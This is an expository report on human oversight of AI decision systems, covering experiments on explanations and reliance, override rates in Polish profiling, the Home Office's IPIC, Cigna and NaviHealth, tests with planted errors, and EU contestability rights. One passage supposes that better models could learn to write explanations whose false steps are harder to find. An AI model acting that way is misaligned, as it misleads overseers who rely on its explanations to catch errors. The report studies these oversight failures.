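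People also overrate agreement between an AI's separate verdicts. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. An AI gave its overall verdict, and some participants also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the technical details. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two verdicts agreed, so agreement was not a sign that the AI was right.

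People still treated agreement between the two verdicts as confirmation. When the verdicts agreed, displaying them raised the share of right advice that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, but cut the share of wrong advice that they overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts conflicted, displaying them changed almost nothing. Ignoring the conflict did no harm in this experiment, but a real system may well be less reliable when its parts disagree, and its users might ignore the disagreement too.

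### A small gain in accuracy

Mishra and colleagues also varied whether participants saw a written explanation. Those who did made the right decision about 3 percentage points more often, which is one of the better results for explanations. The researchers call this an improvement in "appropriate reliance", but they define the term as making the right final decision, which people can do more often just by agreeing with the AI more.

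| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |
| Discernment | 9.9 points | 12.3 points |

Most of the gain came from readers following right advice more often. The drop in overrides of wrong advice and the rise in discernment are both small enough to be due to chance. Discernment may have improved modestly, but the study was too small to establish this.

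These participants had bought or appraised used cars before, and they had to spend at least 20 seconds on each listing. They still overrode right advice in 20.8% of all decisions and wrong advice in 9.7%. Because the AI was right 75% of the time, the earlier rule means they needed to reject wrong advice at more than three times the rate of right advice, but they rejected it at only about 1.4 times that rate. Even the most successful group was right in only 66.9% of cases, while copying the AI would have made them right in 75%.

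Older studies had similar results. Mishra and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which found that AI advice improved people's decisions but that adding explanations produced no detectable further improvement. Another review, of 106 experiments, found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two did better alone. However, these averages combine very different tasks and could easily hide some where explanations work well.

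### Logic questions and visual puzzles

One such task may be verbal reasoning. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 university students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Every student saw ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were right and four wrong. One group saw only the answers, and the others also saw the AI's own explanation, an explanation by a human expert, or the probability that the AI gave each option.

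| Students saw | Followed right advice | Corrected wrong advice | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Here, students who saw the AI's explanations were better both at accepting its right answers and at correcting its wrong ones. "Corrected" is a demanding measure, because students had to reject the AI's answer and pick the right one from the rest. Only the group with AI explanations beat the AI's own score of 60%. Agreeing with the AI more often could not alone have produced that result, since a student who always agreed would have scored exactly 60%.

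The result should be taken seriously, but it rests on little data. Each group had 20 students, and all the wrong advice came from the same four questions. The rise from 27.5% to 47.5% is a rise from 22 to 38 corrected answers out of 80. If ChatGPT-5's reasoning had an obvious flaw on two of those questions, four different questions might have shown a much smaller effect. The paper also reports identical test results for error correction and overall accuracy, and one of them is probably a copying error. The evidence for the gain in overall accuracy is firmer because the researchers also compared the groups one by one on that measure.

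The same team found nothing similar with visual puzzles. Another 100 students each worked on ten puzzles, inferring the missing picture in a grid of shapes. The AI was again right on six. Seeing its answer raised accuracy from 24.6% to well over 50%, but no kind of explanation improved on the answer alone. Students who saw a language model's explanation followed 84.2% of right advice and corrected only 16.2% of wrong advice, the lowest correction rate of any group. Those who saw probabilities corrected 37.5%. These differences narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so explanations may not have made wrong advice any harder to correct.

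In a smaller experiment, Cohen and colleagues had 27 students solve similar puzzles in three stages to separate the effect of the AI's answer from that of the explanation. The students were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after seeing an explanation as well. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation.

The AI's probabilities looked promising in the puzzles, where it often spread them over several options when it was unsure. In the logic questions, ChatGPT-5 frequently gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, and students who relied on these numbers did no better than those who saw only the answer. A confidence score helps people tell right advice from wrong only if it is lower when the system is wrong.

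### What the reader is able to check

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld suggested in a 2024 paper, *In Search of Verifiability*, that an explanation is useful to the extent that it lets the reader verify the answer. This may be why the same kind of explanation works for an argument and fails for a picture. Mishra and colleagues likewise say that people need to be able to use an explanation to confirm or reject the advice. An account of how the system reached its conclusion doesn't help with this unless it can also expose a wrong conclusion.

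In this invented example, an AI is right 75% of the time. The first row below shows a reader who judges a fluent rationale by how convincing it sounds, and the second shows a reader who can test the explanation against the evidence.

| Kind of explanation | Passes when AI is right | Passes when AI is wrong | Chance AI is right after a pass | Chance AI is right after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
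| Fluent rationale | 90% | 85% | 76% | 67% |
| Checkable explanation | 95% | 20% | 93% | 16% |

The fluent rationale barely helps readers tell right advice from wrong, even when they read it carefully. When a reader finds it unconvincing, the AI is still right two times out of three, so it still makes sense to follow the advice. A checkable explanation gives the reader good grounds to override the advice if the explanation fails the check.

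The explanations people give each other may fall somewhere between these rows. Khanna and colleagues cite an experiment by Graeber, Roth and Schesch in which explanations helped true answers spread because people gave richer explanations when they were right. A hesitant or thin explanation was a clue that the speaker might be wrong. Khanna and colleagues think their students had no such clue, because the AI's reasons were about equally rich whether it was right or wrong.

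The tasks so far fit the idea reasonably well:

| Task | What the reader could check | What explanations did to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Large mazes | Whether the route crosses a wall | People accepted it less often |
| Logic questions | Whether each step follows from the text | Students corrected it more often |
| Visual puzzles | Whether a description in words matches the shapes | No clear change |
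| Used-car prices | Whether the details match the listing, but not what the car is worth | No clear change |
| Medical cases | Whether the patient has the symptoms, but not what they imply | Students gave the right diagnosis less probability |

The last row suggests that being able to check the facts in an explanation isn't enough for a reader to catch wrong advice. A wrong diagnosis of appendicitis can come with an accurate list of symptoms. A student who checks the list against the case will find every symptom there and may become more confident in the diagnosis. The error is in the step from the symptoms to the diagnosis, or in a symptom that the explanation leaves out, and seeing either requires medical knowledge. In a maze, by contrast, the route is the answer, so a reader who checks the route has checked the answer.

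The pattern could have other causes. Cohen and colleagues point out that their two tasks differed in the model, the quality of the explanations and how well the probabilities matched the AI's errors, as well as in how easily students could check the reasoning. Turning a verbal description back into shapes is also hard, so effort may have mattered as much as verifiability. The best evidence that checking itself matters comes from the mazes, where the researchers kept the task the same and changed only how easily people could follow the route.

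A text-based task doesn't guarantee success either. The expert explanations in the logic experiment came from earlier research by Bansal and colleagues, and Mishra and colleagues report that explanations in that research made people accept both right and wrong advice. Marusich and colleagues cite another experiment with LSAT questions, by Bo and colleagues, in which people working with a language model were less accurate than the model alone. ChatGPT-5's explanations may have been clearer than earlier ones, and clear reasoning makes a false step easier to spot. If so, better models could make explanations more useful for oversight, but they could equally learn to write explanations whose false steps are harder to find.

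A direct test would keep the questions, the model and the explanations the same, and vary only whether participants can check the explanations. Half the participants could keep the passage on screen while they read the explanation, and the other half could lose access to it after giving their first answer. If explanations help mainly because readers can check them, they should improve discernment much more in the first group.

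If an explanation of a loan applicant's score cites €12,000 of existing debt, the loan officer can look up the debt. If the applicant repaid it last month, the officer has found a mistake and a reason to override the score. But the officer can't look up whether the applicant will repay the new loan. Explanations of forecasts are therefore better for catching wrong inputs than wrong predictions, and a bank could make wrong inputs easier to catch by showing the source and date of each fact beside it.

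## Whether overseers overrule the AI, and what makes them do it

A loan officer who finds that an applicant has already repaid the debt behind a bad score still has to reject the AI's recommendation to correct the error. Few organisations publish how often their staff overrule AI recommendations. Most of what outsiders know about overrides in real services comes from investigations by researchers, journalists and campaigners.

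### Override rates in real services

The Polish profiling algorithm, which employment advisers had formal authority to override, is one of the better-documented cases. It dates from 2014 and ran until 2019, the latter date according to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights. According to HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, unemployed people answered multiple-choice questions, and their score put them in one of three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. About 2% were placed in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, adds that the tool deprived people of a right of appeal, so the adviser was often the only person who could correct a wrong profile.

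The research group AlgorithmWatch reported in 2019 that advisers changed the system's profile in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. It attributed this to advisers' lack of time, fear of their superiors and belief that the process was objective.

In Britain, the Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, or IPIC, to recommend what officials should do next about a migrant's case. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* is based on documents that the campaign group obtained after a year of freedom-of-information requests. The training materials mention deportations, bail conditions and the settlement scheme for EU citizens. The Home Office withheld some of the tool's rules, saying migrants could exploit them, and the information regulator, the ICO (2024), accepted a refusal of this kind. The ICO also records the Home Office's assurance that staff can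 accept or reject every recommendation and that there are "no targets on levels of accept and rejects". The assurance rules out targets as a source of pressure on officials, but it doesn't include how often they reject recommendations.

The best-known American figures measure how quickly doctors at the health insurer Cigna signed denials. They come from records that the news organisation ProPublica obtained while working with The Capitol Forum. Cigna's algorithm compares each claim with a list of the tests and treatments the insurer accepts for each illness. When a claim didn't match, a company doctor had to sign the denial. In two months of 2022, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

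Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the system is meant to speed up payment and reviews claims only after patients have been treated. The records list only denials, so they can't be used to calculate an override rate. But it is very unlikely that the doctors read the patients' files, because reviewing these claims at five minutes a file would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time for the two months.

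### What a low override rate can show

An overseer who never overrules a perfect system is doing nothing wrong. To interpret an override rate, we need to know how many of the recommendations were wrong. If e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, C the share of wrong ones that the overseer rejects and F the share of right ones that the overseer rejects, then

override rate = e × C + (1 − e) × F

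An organisation usually knows only the left side. The same rate is compatible with excellent oversight and with almost none, as it is here for an override rate of 1%:

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Most errors that overseers can have caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | All of them |
| 5% | 1 in 5 |
| 20% | 1 in 20 |

These are upper limits, which overseers reach only if they never reject a correct recommendation. A low override rate is therefore informative even with only a rough estimate of the AI's error rate.

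In Poland, errors were probably common. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the data on unemployed people were unreliable and that the designers had misapplied a psychometric model and built the formula around prior assumptions instead of adjusting it to the results of their analyses. If only 5% of profiles were wrong, advisers, who changed fewer than 1% of all profiles, missed at least four in five errors. But the true share is unknown, and it is not obvious what a particular person's correct profile would have been.

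In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either an AI that discriminated or one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow the advice of either AI (*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 2025).

Having a person in charge therefore did not prevent the discrimination. With the fair AI, participants' choices were less biased by gender but still affected by their own prejudices. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override. The participants were not entirely to blame, because discrimination is a pattern across many decisions, and someone who sees one candidate at a time may have no way of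 noticing it.

### The same mark from a colleague and from an AI

People may also be more or less willing to overrule an AI than a colleague. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise marked 5 out of 10, supposedly by either a colleague or an AI, and entered the mark they thought it deserved.

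The mark of 5 was always wrong, but in different directions. Some teachers saw a student with four of five answers correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. The other teachers saw a student with only one correct answer, which made the fair mark 2 and the 5 too lenient. A checklist stated which answers were correct, so teachers could work out the fair mark without knowing the subject.

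The table shows how far the teachers' marks were, on average, from the fair mark. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points from the fair mark.

| Mark under review | From a colleague | From an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when they thought it came from an AI. The paper's headline figure is a gap 22% larger, or 0.30 points (95% interval 0.10 to 0.50), after adjusting for differences between teachers. Without that adjustment, the average gap was 0.20 points larger, or about 14%.

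The label made no detectable difference for the lenient mark. The interval (−0.63 to 0.41) doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, but a direct comparison did find a difference between the two effects.

How little the teachers corrected matters more than the label. Even with the answer practically in front of them, they removed only about half of the harsh error and well under half of the lenient one, whether the mark was attributed to the AI or to a colleague. Some may have had other reasons, such as reluctance to give a struggling student a 2. But people evidently stay close to a first mark even when they think a colleague gave it, so replacing the AI with a person would not solve the problem.

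The paper's account of why the AI label mattered is less convincing. Goulas and colleagues attribute 73% of the effect on harsh marks to a belief that the AI was competent. Yet they report that teachers rated the human grader as more able than the AI in both situations. They also asked for these ratings only after the teachers had entered a mark. The effect appeared mainly among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or were confident with technology, but these comparisons are uncertain too, because the results for some of the groups overlap.

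No student's grade depended on the exercise, and the AI gave no reasons for its mark. Still, the direction of the effect is worrying for anyone who relies on overseers to protect people from harsh decisions, such as refusing a loan or allowing only a short stay in a rehabilitation clinic.

### How organisations make disagreement costly

None of the Greek teachers had to justify a correction to a manager. But Privacy International found in the Home Office documents that officials using IPIC must give a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one. It also found that officials have less time to change their decision after accepting a recommendation, such as one to deport someone, than after rejecting it.

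Unlike the effort of checking a recommendation, the effort of rejecting it remains even when the official is certain it is wrong. Suppose correcting an error is worth €2 to an official, and rejecting a recommendation requires a written reason that takes five minutes. If the official's time is worth €36 an hour, writing the reason costs €3. The official then does better by accepting a recommendation that is plainly wrong, and no improvement to the AI's explanation would change that.

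Requiring officials to give reasons for overrides discourages them from rejecting recommendations out of prejudice or whim, and gives developers a record of what the system gets wrong. Privacy International infers from the system's design that officials will tend to rubber-stamp its recommendations, but has no figures showing that they do. The inference is still reasonable, because officials also face backlogs and casework targets.

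An employer can also directly penalise staff who disagree with an AI. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, used an algorithm to predict how long elderly patients would need in a nursing home after an illness or injury. The health news site STAT found that NaviHealth told case managers to keep stays within 3% of the algorithm's prediction, and later within 1%, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). The Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI* says employees who didn't comply risked dismissal.

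The target left case managers little room to depart from the algorithm's prediction. STAT's reporters, Ross and Herman, describe a patient for whom the algorithm predicted a stay of 16.6 days. Three per cent of that is 12 hours, and one per cent is 4 hours. The target applied to patients overall, so a case manager could in principle keep one patient longer by sending others home early, but would hardly be free to judge each patient separately.

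When case managers did argue that a patient needed more time, the company's doctors deferred to the algorithm, so the objection made no difference to the patient. UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that it does not use the tool to decide coverage and bases decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

Cigna used a gentler method. It sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many of the algorithm's cases they had cleared. One doctor cleared 121,000 in two months. Doctors had reason not to open case files even without a rule against it, because anyone who opened them regularly would soon have the lowest count.

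Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues from the Polish case that research on oversight has concentrated on the limits of people's thinking and neglected their working conditions. She groups those conditions into policy, organisation, professional standards and technology. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a similar argument about medicine, that real oversight requires knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene. An explanation provides some of the knowledge, but the other three requirements depend on the employer.

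### Making people answer first

Researchers have mostly tried to change how the overseer thinks, which is easier in an experiment than changing how an employer behaves. The best-known technique is cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to replace an ingredient in a meal with one that had fewer carbohydrates but a similar flavour. Some saw an AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to wait for the suggestion, ask for it or make their own choice first.

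People in the cognitive forcing groups accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion and explanation straight away. They still accepted some, and they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The technique also helped people who enjoy mental effort (those with a high "need for cognition") more than it helped others. An employer who introduced it could therefore expect complaints, and less improvement among staff who don't enjoy mental effort, even though they most need the help.

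Two of the designs also took more time because they made people wait or work out an answer twice. The experiment used online participants and tasks about meals, so it couldn't show whether professionals would tolerate these designs all day.

In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) questioned whether people who answer first think harder about the AI's reasons. They tested this by measuring what people learned, on the assumption that people remember only what they have thought about. Participants judged which of two meals had more fat, protein, fibre or carbohydrate. Each nutrition fact, such as that avocados are high in fat, came up three times. The first time tested whether the participant already knew it, the second came with help, and the third tested whether the help had taught them anything.

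In an experiment with 268 people, some participants answered first and then saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation. They made better decisions than people without help but learned nothing from the explanations. The result was the same in another experiment with 251 people, where participants saw both before answering. On this evidence, answering first did not make people study the explanations.

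### The heart-sounds trial

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tried the technique in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to judge whether recorded heart sounds were normal or abnormal.

Each physician heard 40 recordings in four blocks of ten, with advice from an AI that was supposedly 96% accurate. The researchers had chosen its answers so that its accuracy fell from 90% in the first block to 60%, then 50%, then 0%. The last block also combined the sound of one recording with the picture of another, as a further sign that something had broken. Half the physicians saw the AI's answer before giving their own, while the other half answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs.

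Physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, physicians who saw the AI's output before answering were right 65% of the time, compared with 52% for those who answered first. Answering first had been expected to help most when the AI was failing.

It is less certain that answering first did harm than that it failed to help. In the last block, the group that answered first scored 13 points lower, but each group had only 24 people and scores varied widely. The 95% interval, calculated roughly from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from about 2 points in favour of answering first to about 27 points against it. Across all four blocks, the two groups did about equally well.

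Because there were only two possible answers, a physician in the last block could be right only by overruling the AI. The physicians therefore overruled 58% of its wrong recommendations, a far higher share than employment advisers appear to overrule in the Polish figures. Most seemed not to realise that the AI had become less reliable. Only 6 of the 48 mentioned it afterwards, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

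Among physicians in the group that answered first, initial answers stayed about as accurate as before, but the physicians became less confident in them and then abandoned many of the correct ones. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% made them doubt themselves rather than the AI.

That would have been a sensible response to false information. Take a physician who is right 75% of the time and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time. (The 75% is an illustrative figure.) When the two disagree, exactly one of them is right. The chance that it is the AI is

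(0.96 × 0.25) / (0.96 × 0.25 + 0.04 × 0.75) = 0.24 / 0.27 ≈ 89%

so the physician should normally switch. Making this person think harder before seeing the AI's answer would do little good, since the mistake is in the 96%.

A hospital could make better use of the first answers by recording them and counting disagreements with the AI across all its staff. By the same numbers, if the AI were 96% accurate, a physician's first answer would differ from the AI's in 27% of cases, or about 3 in every block of 10. When the AI is always wrong, the two differ whenever the physician is right, which is 7 or 8 times in 10. The hospital could therefore raise the alarm within days, even if each physician had switched to the AI's answer every time. Schlicker and colleagues also think that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy physician to notice a malfunction, although they did not test any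 way of doing so.

The trial was also limited because its AI gave a verdict without reasons and failed faster and more completely than real systems usually do. Answering first may work when the AI offers reasons that a person can compare with their own, or when the person is confident about the task. These physicians rated their own skill with a stethoscope at 3 out of 5.

In the first block, the physicians also rejected too much good advice. They were right 81% of the time, but would have been right 90% of the time if they had copied the AI. The same people relied on the AI too little and too much within about an hour, which is a problem for any remedy that only makes people more suspicious or more trusting.

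The closest evidence from outside a laboratory is the field experiment mentioned earlier, in which loan officers made better decisions after being encouraged to evaluate an AI critically. Encouragement demands much less of people than a compulsory first answer and takes less time.

### Giving the reasons without the recommendation

If people copy the AI's answer because they can see it, one remedy is to show them only the explanation. Gajos and Mamykina did this in a third experiment with 221 people, then repeated it with 300. Participants were told, for example, that avocados are a significant source of fat, and had to work out for themselves which meal contained more fat. They made better decisions than people without help and, unlike participants in the other experiments, learned the nutrition facts.

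This is good evidence that people think about an explanation when they need it to reach an answer, but it doesn't show that they catch more errors, because the simulated AI was always right. Participants had been told only that it was right "most of the time". If it had wrongly claimed that avocados were low in fat, people might have reasoned carefully from that claim and chosen the wrong meal.

A bank could apply the idea by giving the officer the applicant's debts, income and repayment record, with a note on what matters about each, and hiding the score until the officer had decided. The officer could not copy the score, but would also lose whatever accuracy it adds, so the bank might turn down more people whom the AI had correctly judged to be safe. Reaching a decision from the evidence also takes longer than approving one, which would defeat the purpose of a system bought to save time.

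The design therefore suits the most important cases better than it suits every case. The X-ray card described earlier is a compromise, because it appeared alongside the AI's answer but still seemed to make people look at the image again. Researchers have so far tried both ideas only in experiments.

### Showing explanations selectively

A less drastic option is to keep the recommendation but show explanations only some of the time. Khanna and colleagues propose, based on a simulation, showing them only when the AI is more than 85% confident. The rationale is that explanations mostly make people follow the advice, so a hospital should show them when the advice is probably right. This might reduce overreliance on doubtful recommendations and would save some reading time. It could also increase underreliance, because some low-confidence recommendations are right but would appear without an explanation.

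A rule based on confidence works only if the confidence figure is accurate. ChatGPT-5 gave very high probabilities to some of its wrong answers to logic questions, and such a rule would attach a fluent explanation to those errors. Similarly, physicians in the heart-sounds trial had read that the AI was 96% accurate, and nobody corrected that figure as the AI's answers got worse.

Another variation leaves out part of each explanation, so that the reader has to complete it. De Jong and colleagues presented this as a form of cognitive forcing in a 2025 paper, and reported less overreliance. Partial explanations are poorly suited to legal purposes, because a person who asks why a bank refused them a loan should not have to work out part of the answer. A bank that used partial explanations for its officers would still need full ones for its customers.

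### Planting known errors

In most workplaces, nobody knows how many errors reviewers miss. In the essay *A human in the loop is not a control*, Neely (2026) argues that an untested review step provides only a signature. Neely recommends that executives who rely on human review add cases with known errors, measure how often reviewers catch them, and set thresholds at which the AI must defer. Mitchell and colleagues proposed something similar for people who supervise AI agents.

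Neither proposal includes a trial, but the practice exists elsewhere. Airports use software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener reports them. Anthropic's test with a dangerous command used the same method once. Nearly every experiment on overreliance also uses this principle, because researchers must know where the errors are to count the ones people miss.

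Planted errors supply the missing numbers in the override formula. Suppose reviewers at a bank catch 60% of planted errors and wrongly reject 2% of recommendations that the bank has verified as right. If they override 5% of ordinary recommendations, the formula can be turned round to estimate how many of those are wrong:

e = (0.05 − 0.02) / (0.60 − 0.02) ≈ 5%

Out of 1,000 ordinary recommendations, about 52 would then be wrong. The reviewers would catch 31 of these errors and miss 21, and they would also reject 19 good recommendations. The bank could not have learned any of this from the 5% override rate alone.

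If the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the bank will overestimate how many errors its staff catch and underestimate how many the AI makes. For example, a tenfold mistake in someone's income is easy to plant and find. It is harder to plant or find a case where the model penalises a postcode without listing it in the explanation, and reviewers who catch most income mistakes may still miss every case of this kind.

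It takes a long time to measure how well one reviewer catches errors. If one file in every 100 contains a planted error, someone who reviews 40 files a day will see two a week, or 20 in ten weeks. If that person catches 12 of the 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. That range is too wide to justify a bonus or a warning, but ten weeks would be enough to get a usable average for a department of 50 reviewers.

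The extra work is small, at one file in 100. The larger risks are that staff become suspicious and reject more good recommendations, and that a planted error is carried out. The organisation can easily monitor the first risk if it also includes recommendations it knows to be right and doesn't reward staff for rejections alone. For the second, it needs a very reliable way to stop a planted recommendation, such as one to deport someone, from taking effect.

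Planting errors can measure how vigilant people are, but it may not make them more vigilant. Even if it does, the effect may not last. The testers in Anthropic's study became less likely to refuse the dangerous command as the session went on, though they didn't know it was planted.

### Requiring reasons for acceptance

Requiring a reason for every decision would be the most direct way to fix the asymmetry in IPIC. Accepting a recommendation would no longer be the easier option, and courts and auditors would have a record to examine. A solicitor quoted by Privacy International says that officials sometimes accept IPIC's recommendations without giving reasons, including in decisions about people in immigration detention.

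Requiring officials to give reasons whether they accept or reject a recommendation would take considerable time. If an official makes 60 decisions a day and each reason takes a minute, the rule uses up an hour, which the official might recover by spending less time on the files themselves. The rule might even increase overreliance. People in Spillner's experiment tended to stick with answers they had spent time on, and an official who has just written a paragraph defending a recommendation may find it harder to change their mind. So far the case for the rule rests on argument, and no trial has shown how often officials would reject recommendations under it.

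Cigna's denials show how such a rule could fail. Cigna refused a claim for a $350 blood test from Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, in a letter that called the test "not medically necessary" and carried a medical director's name. That director had denied about 60,000 claims in a single month. When van Terheyden appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previous record of vitamin D deficiency, the condition the test was meant to detect. An independent reviewer eventually decided that the test had been justified. Cigna gave a reason both times it refused the claim, and a language model could now write thousands more such reasons at almost no cost.

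An organisation could reduce both problems by asking for reasons in a random tenth of acceptances, which would take the official six minutes a day instead of an hour. It could ask for a fact that isn't in the AI's explanation and that only someone who had opened the file would know, such as the date of the applicant's last repayment. It could also make rejections quicker, for example by letting the official choose from a short list of reasons and add details only when a case needs them.

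## Whether affected people use explanations to contest decisions

When an overseer lets a wrong decision through, the affected person may be the only one left with a reason to object. Nick van Terheyden eventually won the dispute with Cigna over a blood test but, unlike most patients, van Terheyden is a doctor. Contestability, the practical ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have it reconsidered, depends on much more than whether the refusal letter gives reasons.

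### What a successful challenge takes

An applicant whom a bank has wrongly refused a loan has to:

1. find out that an automated system was involved and that there is a way to challenge the result
2. get the reasons and read them
3. recognise a ground for objecting
4. decide that an appeal is worth the time, money and worry
5. reach someone who has the power to change the decision.

*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), which analyses submissions from bodies such as the information commissioner of the Australian state of Victoria, describes a similar sequence. According to the submissions, people need an explanation to decide whether to appeal and to find grounds for an appeal. But none of the submissions describes in any detail how people would appeal, not even whether they would use a website or write a letter.

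Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, lists what can go wrong when people try to contest a decision. They may get no reasons, or get reasons with no evidence to test them against. They may have evidence but nowhere to take it, or face reviewers who follow no clear standard. They may even win and see nothing change, as when a credit bureau admits an error but leaves it in the file. Of these problems, a better explanation solves only the lack of reasons.

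Stewart also examined 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Among those that had ended, claimants with at least some access to evidence about the system won 101 of 109, while those with none won 1 of 11. This gap is limited evidence that access helps claimants win. Stewart warns that the cases that reach a court are not typical, and one researcher did all the coding. Claimants also counted as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and people who can do that probably have a stronger case regardless. Even full access didn't help in six cases against online platforms, because American law shields platforms from liability.

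### Rights to an explanation and a challenge

The best-known rights are in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask an organisation for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Article 22(3) lets them ask for human intervention, give their point of view, and contest the decision. Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, so a bank may argue that it doesn't apply when a loan officer is involved.

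The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive makes that argument harder to make. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a commentary on these laws, Article 18(8) applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing. Since 20 November 2026, applicants have been able to ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, give their view and request a review of the decision.

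Article 86 of the AI Act covers a wider range of decisions, including those about jobs, credit, and life and health insurance. When an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly harms someone's interests, that person may obtain "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the decision's main elements, but the Article adds no right of appeal.

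Since February 2026, Article 22C of the UK GDPR has set out safeguards for automated decisions. According to *Look before you leap*, a guide from the lenders' trade association CCTA, UK data protection law requires firms to tell customers that a decision was automated, explain in plain language how the system reached it, and offer a clear way to reach a person and dispute the result.

American lenders already have to send notices to people they turn down. Stewart cites the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires disclosures and a way to dispute errors, and similar protections in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A notice might give "insufficient credit history" as a reason, and it arrives whether or not the applicant suspects a mistake. In the EU, people generally have to request an explanation of their own case, so these rights mainly help those who already have doubts.

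### A phone contract for €10 a month

People who ask for an explanation can wait years to get one. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerns a woman identified as CK. A mobile phone company refused her a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the firm to explain the logic of the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to disclose more than it already had.

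The Federal Administrative Court ruled against Dun & Bradstreet in October 2019. The firm had sent CK a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which the court considered too little for her to understand how the firm had arrived at the score. The ruling became final, but the firm supplied nothing further. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the firm had done enough, so CK went to court again.

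The Vienna court noticed that the information CK had received contradicted the refusal. It described her credit standing as very good, but the phone company had relied on an assessment that treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. An expert advised the court that CK needed her own data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The expert said the firm should also provide a list of scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

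The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required. The answer came on 27 February 2025:

- The firm must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which data it used.
- A complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step.
- It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.
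- A firm that claims trade secrecy must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. National law may not rule out access in advance.

The court held that the main purpose of the explanation is to let people use their right to contest the decision. It also said that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain why the actual assessment differed from the result it had sent to CK.

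The court did not adopt the expert's list, so someone in CK's position may still need a regulator or a judge to find out whether an explanation is true. CK had good reason to be suspicious, but if Dun & Bradstreet had sent a plausible list of weaknesses in her finances, she might never have doubted it. She had also been in dispute for more than five years since the 2019 ruling, and she stood to gain an explanation, not a phone contract. The dispute was still not over, because such cases go back to the national court for a decision, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

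### What "€3,000 more income" leaves out

The court's suggestion about different data describes a counterfactual explanation. Suppose a bank refuses anyone with an income below €30,000. It records an applicant's income as €27,000 and writes, "With €3,000 more income, you would have been approved." This is useful to an applicant who hopes to try again next year, but it doesn't show whether this year's refusal was wrong.

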